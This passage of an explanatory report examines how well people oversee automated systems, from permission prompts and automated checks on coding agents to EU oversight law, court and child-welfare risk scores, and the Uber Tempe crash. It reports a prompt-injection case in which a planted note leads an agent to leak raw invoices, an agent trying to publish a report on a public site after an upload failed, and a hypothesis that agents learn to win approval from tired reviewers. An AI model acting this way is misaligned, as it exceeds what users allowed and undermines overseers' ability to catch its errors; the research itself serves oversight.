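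Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude Code, and an agent that does not stop for approval can do more work. Anthropic says that among business customers who adopted the automated check, the people who use it submit about 25% more code changes.

On August 14, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced that it would extend this default to most of its other Claude apps. If the user does nothing, the agent now continues instead of waiting, unless the check blocks it.

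The software developer Simon Willison agreed that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### Why other tests found higher catch rates

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, who did not work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. It attempted 18 actions: 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks, and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 people who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and only 5.9% of the necessary ones.

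In another experiment, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether people miss dangerous requests because the approval prompt leaves out what they need to know. Their paper, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so even an attentive reviewer would see nothing wrong.

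Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. An ordinary prompt briefly described the action. The fullest prompt also quoted the user's original restriction and explained what the action would do, given the earlier steps. The table shows their results, and those of the other two tests, converted to catch rates and false override rates.

| Test | Harmful or excessive requests | Catch rate | False override rate |
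|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planted command | One per session | 13.6% | Not given |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences explained | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

The lower catch rate in Anthropic's test fits the earlier evidence that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But Anthropic's sessions also had many more prompts than Yan's, and the prompts showed technical commands, while Yan's described each action in plain language. Either difference could also have lowered the catch rate, so the table does not show how much rarity alone lowers it.

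Much of the improvement in Hossain and colleagues' experiment came from giving people more information. The catch rate was 67.5% when the facts were listed in time order and 75.8% when the same facts were organized around the consequence, a difference that could be due to chance.

People took about twice as long over each decision with the fullest version of the prompt as with the ordinary one, and they blocked more harmless requests. If only 1% of requests were harmful, people using the fullest version would wrongly block about 19 more harmless requests for every extra harmful one they stopped. That would be worthwhile for requests to send confidential files, but probably not for routine edits that the developer can undo.

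Uninformative prompts also contribute to real accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports showed both problems. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a script called setup.py allows whatever the script contains. The reports cannot show how often users approve such requests safely.

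### Checking the finished code

A developer who approves commands without reading them might still catch mistakes in the finished code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who each supervised a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic tests did not detect. The instructions warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

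Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers' stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to which code needs another look. Time spent was a better guide, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

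In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the tests. These failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and overall, people detected hidden mistakes at about the same rate before and after a visible failure. If the pattern is real, an occasional obvious error will not keep a reviewer alert for a whole day.

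Records of real code reviews show approval rates rising over a longer period. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Meanwhile, approval rates for human-written code in the same projects declined.

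Yu and colleagues think falling attention explains this better than a justified growth in trust. The fall in comments doesn't show which explanation is right, since better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The agents were updated during the year, so their code may have improved, but the researchers did not measure its quality directly. Planting known mistakes in some submissions would help distinguish the two explanations.

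An employer can also infer little about how a developer handles permission requests from how carefully they review code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not significant.

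### Has supervision declined or changed form?

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's February study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

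Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: people stop approving each step and instead watch for problems. The figures are consistent with that explanation. For example, if users interrupted 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% when approving automatically, doubling the share of automatic sessions from 20% to 40% would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%, assuming equally long sessions. Comparing interruption rates in the two kinds of session would test the explanation.

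Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic mentions some of them. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more guidance. New users started with manual approval because it was the default, so some of the shift may come from people changing a setting they never wanted. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may have worked differently from the start.

People seem to interrupt mostly to steer the agent toward a better result. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, compared with 34% who did so because it was about to run a risky command. Steering may prevent some harm, but more steering does not show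 that people catch more dangerous actions.

Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not seem to compensate with other precautions. Wu and colleagues found that these developers more often approved actions without close review when the agent asked for permission, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Only 20% of all respondents kept or checked a log of the agent's actions.

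It is also unclear how closely people watch coding agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 69% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they interrupted or redirected agents. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that live monitoring was rare among 17 experienced developers interviewed in mid-2025. Most of them gave agents small tasks and checked the results afterward. People who truthfully say they intervene when needed can still notice only the problems that slow them down.

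The way people supervise agents has therefore changed, but these records do not show whether supervision has become less effective at preventing harm. Unlike approval, interrupting can come too late, because a command can delete a folder before anyone has read it. Anthropic concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action. Its later test supports this by showing that such approval may catch little, but it does not show that watching works better, because no group in the test watched an agent without approving its actions.

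### The argument that agents degrade oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, argues that the way companies design and use agents makes people worse at overseeing them. It builds on Bainbridge's point that automation weakens the skills people need when the automation fails.

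They argue that a developer supervising an agent is trying to finish a task while also judging whether each step is safe. This means keeping track of the agent's goal, its plan, its earlier actions and a large volume of text that appears faster than anyone can read it. Repeated requests for approval, they say, then encourage quick, habitual answers, and it is hard to switch to careful thought when an unusual request appears.

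Mitchell and colleagues add that weaker oversight could affect the agents too. If a company trains its agents using approval as a sign of success, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that tired people readily accept. Those people would then scrutinize the agents even less.

The evidence is strongest for fatigue within a session, where catch rates fell from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test. Lasting loss of skill is plausible, but the evidence is still indirect. Several developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study found agent-written code harder to understand than their own, which could happen without loss of skill. The training loop is a hypothesis. The nearest test so far, of Anthropic's preference model (see the previous section), found little sign of such an effect, but it did not involve agents asking for approval.

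Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, in six groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Record your own view before seeing the agent's; verify an action before a consequential step |
| Choice of decisions | Set limits within which the agent can act freely; review related changes together |
| Monitoring the reviewer | Plant known errors; check whether reviews get faster while approvals stay constant |
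| Training | Practice the work without AI; learn to notice your own fatigue |
| Scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks |
| Job design | Separate the reviewer from those who benefit from approval; drop targets that reward speed |

The paper collects these ideas from earlier research and adds some of its own, but does not test them on people supervising agents. Some may not help. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who recorded their own answer first were no better at rejecting the program's wrong answers. Separating the reviewer from the person who benefits is also hard when a developer uses an agent alone.

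Planted errors look more promising because they measure the share of errors a person catches, which approval records do not. Anthropic's test used the same method. An employer would need many planted errors to judge one person, though. A developer who caught 10 of 20 planted commands could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so estimating the rate for a whole team would be more practical. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use it to rate performance.

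They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorize, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. They also respond to the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but say that tired people may not use them and that no interface can fix a bad schedule. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that a better interface can help a good deal, at least over 12 decisions, but it is unknown whether the benefit would last over 200.

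The last objection is that agents will become safe enough not to need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this has not happened yet, and that training on people's preferences may reward agents for seeming trustworthy. Anthropic has taken a middle position with its new default, which leaves most approvals to another AI system. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for matters that need no judgment, but Anthropic's check has to judge whether the user authorized an action.

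### From single approvals to plans and exceptions

If people cannot pay attention to every request, they could approve the plan and then deal only with exceptions. Major agent platforms are already moving this way, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It cites OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

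The main advantage of a plan is that it shows how the steps fit together. Many of the problems that lead developers to intervene, such as a misunderstood task or an overcomplicated approach, are easier to see in a plan than in a single command. Correcting them early also saves work. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied often drafted plans with the agent for this reason, and some wrote the most important piece of code themselves to guide it.

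However, an agent may not follow its plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers relied on the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, even when reviewing its finished work. Some dangerous actions also arise only when something goes wrong during the task. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check blocked it. Nobody could have foreseen this attempt from the original plan. Approving a plan is therefore safer if the system also limits what the agent can do while carrying it out.

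The argument for exempting some actions from review is that a reviewer's attention is limited. In the model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make the whole system less safe. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, one of them dangerous, and the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous requests in the first 50 and 5% in the rest. The average chance of catching the dangerous one is 11%. If a filter sends the reviewer only 10 requests and includes the dangerous one 89% of the time, the chance rises only to 15%, because the reviewer still catches just 17% of the dangerous requests they see. Exemptions therefore help much more if reviewers also read each request more carefully when there are fewer of them.

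Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that people review requests more carefully when they have fewer of them. In a second group of 44 people, an AI model approved 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10, including all 7 that went too far, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of those 7, compared with 59.6% for the people who reviewed all 18 actions. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the shorter list made people more careful. Eighteen requests may also have been too few to tire anyone, in which case the experiment could not show the benefit of reducing them.

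A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each. Such rules reduce a reviewer's work only if people are willing to choose "allow" or "never," and this group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action, though Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment.

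The choice of exceptions also matters because, as in READY, whatever the filter lets through gets no human review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when its instructions were ambiguous. On the most complex tasks in Anthropic's February study, Claude already stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, although the study did not establish whether it stopped at the right moments.

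Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Its testers saw dozens of prompts on a project that was not theirs, so their 13.6% catch rate is weak evidence of how often an engineer would catch problems when reviewing two such changes a week on a system they run.

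## Laws that require human review, and the records of courts and agencies

The law requires a person to make or check certain decisions, so a judge or welfare agency often cannot drop the human reviewer the way a developer tired of permission prompts can switch them off. These laws are based on the assumption that people can catch a system's mistakes if they have the right information and authority. Courts and agencies have used risk scores long enough for researchers to test this assumption using their records.

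### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring, education, policing, migration and the courts. Article 14 deals with human oversight, and its main duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online copy, includes the amendments of July 2026. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must also enable the people with that job to:

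- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

The list doesn't specify what share of errors reviewers must catch. A recruiter could be warned about automation bias and still approve 300 automated rejections an hour. The general requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system may prove stronger, because a regulator could use it against a design in which reviewers almost never find errors. But technical standards that would help companies interpret the high-risk rules are still in development.

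Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, and requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, although these are some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm. Two checks add less protection than they seem to if both people find the same pair of faces hard to tell apart.

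According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organization that uses the system, called the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Workload is not on the list, though "support" could cover it. The Dagstuhl framework has a similar condition, that oversight be someone's assigned job.

In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division of duties is poorly suited to the problem. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but much of the bias comes from the setting in which people use the system. For example, a software company cannot give a recruiter more time per application. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on automation bias and require both providers and deployers to follow it.

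Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, so there are no compliance records from which to judge whether it works. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed most of the high-risk rules. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The same law softened a general duty on AI literacy, so employers must now support their staff in reaching a sufficient level rather than ensure that they reach it.

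### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, an organization may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the law authorizes it or if the person expressly consents. The organization must then provide safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention.

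Article 22 therefore leads to two configurations. In one, a person takes part in every decision. In the other, the system decides alone and a person looks at the case only if someone objects.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, since a company could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve." EU data protection authorities issued guidelines in 2018 that try to close it by requiring meaningful involvement, rather than a token gesture, from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

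Courts have also looked beyond whether a person was formally involved. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court was not convinced that their part was much more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice considered SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so having a bank employee at the end of the process does not necessarily take the score outside Article 22.

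Under this ruling, override records could become legal evidence. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, it will struggle to show that its staff decide for themselves. Spatola cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who argue that the distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple because automation bias can distort decisions that people formally control.

The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*. The new articles treat a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement," but they allow more automated decisions than before.

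Article 22 of the EU's GDPR remains in force. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a rewrite that could have made automated decisions easier to justify in contracts. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a digital rights group that opposed the change, reports that an early draft from the Council, which represents member states, removed the rewrite. The Council has since agreed its negotiating position on the wider GDPR changes, but talks with the European Parliament could not begin until the Parliament had agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

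### Voluntary guidance in the United States

NIST's guidance on defining oversight roles doesn't give anyone a right to a human reviewer, and no regulator can fine an organization for ignoring it. Its advantage over the EU's two articles is that it suggests collecting data on how often and why people overrule a system. An agency that did this would learn more about its oversight than one that only recorded its reviewers' names and training.

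Spatola cites a brief by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, on stronger frameworks for public-sector AI in the US states of Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana. The frameworks include lists of the systems in use, impact assessments and requirements for human review.

"Human review" can describe different arrangements. For *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in use and sorted the systems by whether a person could affect the final output. Besides the full automation and two kinds of human review they had expected, they found "conditionally autonomous" systems, whose output is final in some cases and goes to a person in others.

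The researchers give the hypothetical example of a social media company that automatically removes posts when its program is confident that they break the rules. A moderator reviews the rest, and a second moderator must agree before any of those posts is removed. The company could truthfully say that people review its removals, even though nobody checks the automatic ones, including those made by mistake. The researchers found the 20 systems largely through their own contacts, so the sample does not show how common each arrangement is. The interviews also did not measure whether reviewers caught errors.

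### Green's objection

The best-known criticism of these laws is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), by Ben Green, who had run the experiments with Chen on how people use risk scores. The final version, published in a journal in 2022, surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a machine, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" review, with features such as explanations or a power to override.

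Green argues that laws requiring human review all depend on people overseeing algorithms well, which people have not shown they can do. Officials defer to algorithms and override them at the wrong times, and they add their own biases. Explanations and warnings do not reliably help.

The second part of the argument is that ineffective oversight is worse than useless, because it makes flawed systems acceptable. An agency that could not defend letting a risk score decide cases can say the score is only advice and a person makes the decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who failed to catch it.

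In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that a judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool whose maker kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to use such scores, partly because judges keep their discretion and can disregard them. It also required a written warning about the tool's limits, but did not ask for evidence that judges who read the warning can tell a bad score from a good one.

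Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and give empirical evidence for its proposed human oversight. The public would then review this case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. A county that wanted a risk score for bail hearings, for example, would need tests showing that judges with the score correct more mistakes than they introduce, not just a promise that judges would have the last word.

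The general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong. In the tests described earlier, catch rates ranged from about 14% for dangerous commands in a long coding session to 76% for requests with a clear account of their consequences. But this range supports Green's proposal, because a legislature cannot know in advance how well a particular group of reviewers will perform. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because it would take evidence that agencies would have rejected or improved their tools if they could not have promised human review.

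### What else a reviewer is for

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe correcting errors as only one of several roles a person can have in an automated decision. The person may also justify the decision, take responsibility for it, slow the process down or protect the dignity of the people it affects. The scholars argue that lawmakers should state which role they want the person to have, since each needs different skills and powers.

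The argument from dignity is that someone who may lose a home or a child should be able to explain the situation to another person. This argument doesn't depend on how many of the program's errors reviewers catch. A hearing can treat someone with respect and still reach the decision the program recommended, but it is a pretense if the official isn't free to change the outcome.

Having someone to hold responsible is a weaker argument for human review on its own. A named official gives the public someone to question, but it is unfair to blame a clerk with 40 seconds per case for an error they had no realistic chance of finding. Green's worry about shifting blame applies most directly here.

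Appeals are different because they change which cases the reviewer sees. Suppose a program refuses 10,000 applications for benefits, and 95% of the refusals are correct. An official who reviewed all of them would improve accuracy only if they were more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a correct one. Now suppose that 40% of wrongly refused people appeal, compared with 5% of those correctly refused. The official receives 200 wrong refusals and 475 correct ones, and the threshold falls from 19 to about 2.4. The applicant may also supply evidence the program never had, such as a payslip.

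In this example, appeals still leave 300 wrong refusals in place because those applicants never object. Appeals also don't correct errors in people's favor, which nobody has a reason to report. The right to human intervention under Article 22 is therefore useful, but it cannot replace checks on the whole system.

Another reply is that reviewers often fail, but institutions can improve them. Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI*, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Remedies include requiring overseers to give reasons, having them decide in groups and having someone else oversee them. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect a system's failures after long exposure to it, and checking that they can use their power to override it in practice.

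This reply and Green's proposal both require evidence about the reviewers, but they differ on timing. Green wants the evidence before adoption, but a test at that stage can miss what happens after officials have used a tool for two years. The records from Kentucky suggest that these later effects matter.

### Kentucky judges

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. The assessment tool rated each defendant's risk of missing court or committing a crime before trial as low, moderate or high. The law made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could depart from it if they gave a reason.

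Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the law's effects using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges set money bail significantly less often when the law took effect. But the number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and these changes eroded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also increased. The law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once Stevenson accounted for differing regional trends.

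These judges moved away from the tool's recommendations. Automation bias, the problem Article 14 addresses, would have kept them close to those recommendations, so a law that guards only against deference would not have covered what they did.

It is less clear that moving away was a mistake. The judges may have gone back to habit without thinking, but they may also have reacted to seeing some defendants they had released miss court or commit crimes. That experience was one-sided, though, because a judge hears when a released defendant is arrested again but never learns that a detained one would have caused no trouble.

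*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright's study of the same law, compared defendants with similar risk scores and found that, among those with moderate risk, judges were more likely to override the default of release for black defendants than for white ones. A tool applied to everyone in the same way can still have unequal effects if officials choose when to override it.

### Child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania

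In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 a program has used government records about the family to estimate the chance that the county will later remove the child from the home, and has given each report a score from 1 to 20. By default, the county investigates the reports with the highest scores, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

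For a time, a technical fault made the program miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test the workers by recalculating the scores correctly and comparing them with the ones shown on screen.

The workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they had not ignored it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. Oversight laws are meant to produce this kind of judgment, but Green and Chen's volunteers did not show it in the laboratory, where they relied on a program no more when it was right than when it was wrong.

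Unlike the volunteers, the workers had heard from the person who made the report and could look up much of the family's history themselves. If the program had miscounted a family's previous cases, a worker might notice that the score did not fit the file.

The study doesn't give a catch rate in the sense used earlier, because a correctly calculated score is only a better estimate and can still be wrong about a particular child. The study also involved only one kind of fault. Workers who notice that a score conflicts with the file may not notice that a model has learned a misleading pattern from accurate files.

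*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) later examined four years of decisions in the same county and found that workers also reduced a racial disparity. The difference between the shares of black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points with the workers deciding, and would have been 20 if the county had followed the program alone. In interviews, workers described looking at the whole situation and adjusting for what the program could not take into account. The results on accuracy were more mixed, and a smaller disparity does not by itself show that more children were safe.

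### Outcomes that nobody sees

In bail and child-welfare records, the decision affects whether anyone learns the right answer, a problem that scans and quizzes mostly avoid. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants and a judge detains them all. None commits a crime outside, so every override looks like a success, even if 90 would have behaved well. If the judge instead releases 100 people whom the tool would have detained and 20 are arrested, the record shows 20 failures. An agency that scores its staff on such records will encourage them to detain people.

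Random assignment solves part of this problem. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. The judge received the scores and a recommendation in a random half of cases and decided without them in the rest.

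An invented example shows why this helps. Each group has 1,000 defendants.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 700 |
| Released and arrested again | 140 | 120 |
| Released and not arrested | 560 | 580 |

Because the groups were assigned at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would be arrested if released. The judge who saw the score released 20 fewer of these people, and so must have detained 20 more. By the same reasoning, that judge detained 20 fewer people who would not have been arrested. The score prevented about 40 wrong decisions, although nobody knows the total number of wrong decisions.

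The real trial found no such gain. In the first results, from about 1,900 cases, the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterward. Imai and colleagues reported suggestive evidence that the scores led to milder decisions for women and to stricter ones for men with high scores.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analyzed the trial further in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and found that the tool's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. They also found that replacing the judge with the tool or a large language model would have made the decisions worse.

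This comparison is less direct than the one between the two groups. When a judge imposed bail on someone the tool would have released, nobody can observe what that person would have done without bail, so the researchers calculated the range of results that the data allowed.

The Dane County results support keeping a judge rather than automating the decision, but they weaken the case for giving the judge a score, which achieved little. A county in this position might reasonably choose not to spend money on scores. The results come from one county and one simple tool, so they do not show that judges generally outperform algorithms.

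Another large study of bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), had contrary results. It used differences between judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, which an average over all the judges would have concealed.

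A more recent trial in child protection was more encouraging. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether workers screening maltreatment reports could see an algorithm's score. Access to the tool reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries and narrowed racial disparities. Hospitals record injuries whether or not an agency has investigated the family, so this outcome is visible for every child. It also measures harm directly, whereas removal from the home is partly the agency's own decision.

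### What override rates can show

A very low override rate can be a sign of a problem even without data on outcomes. From 2014, Poland used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks were supposed to check the result and could change it. The research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that clerks changed it in fewer than one in 100 cases. Reported reasons included lack of time, fear of their supervisors and a belief that the program was objective.

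If the program was wrong about 10% of people, clerks who changed fewer than 1% of its results corrected fewer than 10% of its errors. Such a low rate of changes would have been harmless only if the program was almost always right, and no one should expect that accuracy when sorting people by their job prospects.

High override rates are harder to interpret. Frequent overrides show that officials feel free to disagree, which is evidence that they aren't approving recommendations automatically. But officials may be correcting errors carefully, acting out of habit or showing bias. In Kentucky, the trend over time showed that the law's effect was fading, and comparing defendants with similar scores showed a racial difference. Neither measure could show which individual decisions were right.

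An override may also reflect a goal that the tool leaves out. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied risk scores for sentencing in Virginia. Judges often gave young defendants shorter sentences than their scores implied, even though young people are more likely to offend again. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they see young people as less to blame. A researcher who counted only later crimes would record these overrides as errors, even if many judges would consider them just.

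An agency can learn more by recording what the official would have decided without the score, the reason for any override and the information the override relied on. It could also have a second official judge a random sample of cases without seeing the score. This would show whether the first official's decisions follow the facts of the case or the score, though not what a detained person would have done if released.

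### Why discretion helped in one place and not in another

Given discretion, workers in Allegheny County resisted bad scores, while judges in Kentucky gradually returned to their old habits. Several differences between the settings may have contributed, but the two studies measured different things, so comparing them can't isolate a cause.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that call workers had more independent information than judges did. Call workers had details from the caller and access to the family's records, which gave them an independent basis for doubting the score. Kentucky judges typically set bail in a brief phone call with a court officer, and the facts they heard overlapped heavily with those used to calculate the score. Angelova and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the judges who beat the algorithm seemed to make better use of relevant information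 that it lacked, while the others tended to overreact to striking events.

Whether a reviewer can catch an error also depends on the kind of error. A worker can catch a wrongly calculated score if it conflicts with the file they have open. But a bail score can be calculated correctly and still be a poor guide to what one defendant will do, and even a careful judge cannot tell which defendants it will be wrong about.

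Judges and call workers probably also have different incentives. A judge may face angry headlines for releasing someone who then commits a serious crime, but the press rarely covers a person who lost a job during a needless week in jail. For call workers, both kinds of error can do serious harm, since a missed case can end in a child's death and a needless investigation can traumatize a family. Call workers also had to persuade a supervisor before overriding the highest scores.

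These differences suggest that, before relying on a human reviewer, an agency should be able to name the information that would justify an override and show that the reviewer has time to look at it. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 directly addresses these points. A reviewer can have the training and authority that Article 26 requires and still have no information about the case that the program lacks.

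## Investigations of accidents and incidents

An accident investigation provides far more detail about a single failure than a trial or a set of court records can. Investigators can often establish what the system detected, what the person was looking at and which safeguards were missing. They can also use simulations and reconstructions to test whether a missing safeguard would have prevented the harm.

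An investigation cannot establish how often a human-AI arrangement fails, because it begins with a failure and leaves out the uses that ended safely, such as trips on which an inattentive driver got home unharmed. Counting the safe trips as well helps only a little. Uber's self-driving test cars had driven one route in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times before one killed a pedestrian there. One death in 50,000 trips is compatible with a true rate from about one in 9,000 to one in 2 million.

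### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so there was a human on the loop.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, had the car's data, video from inside the car and records of the driver's phone use. The table summarizes the sequence of events in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

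| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" several times | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other," partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
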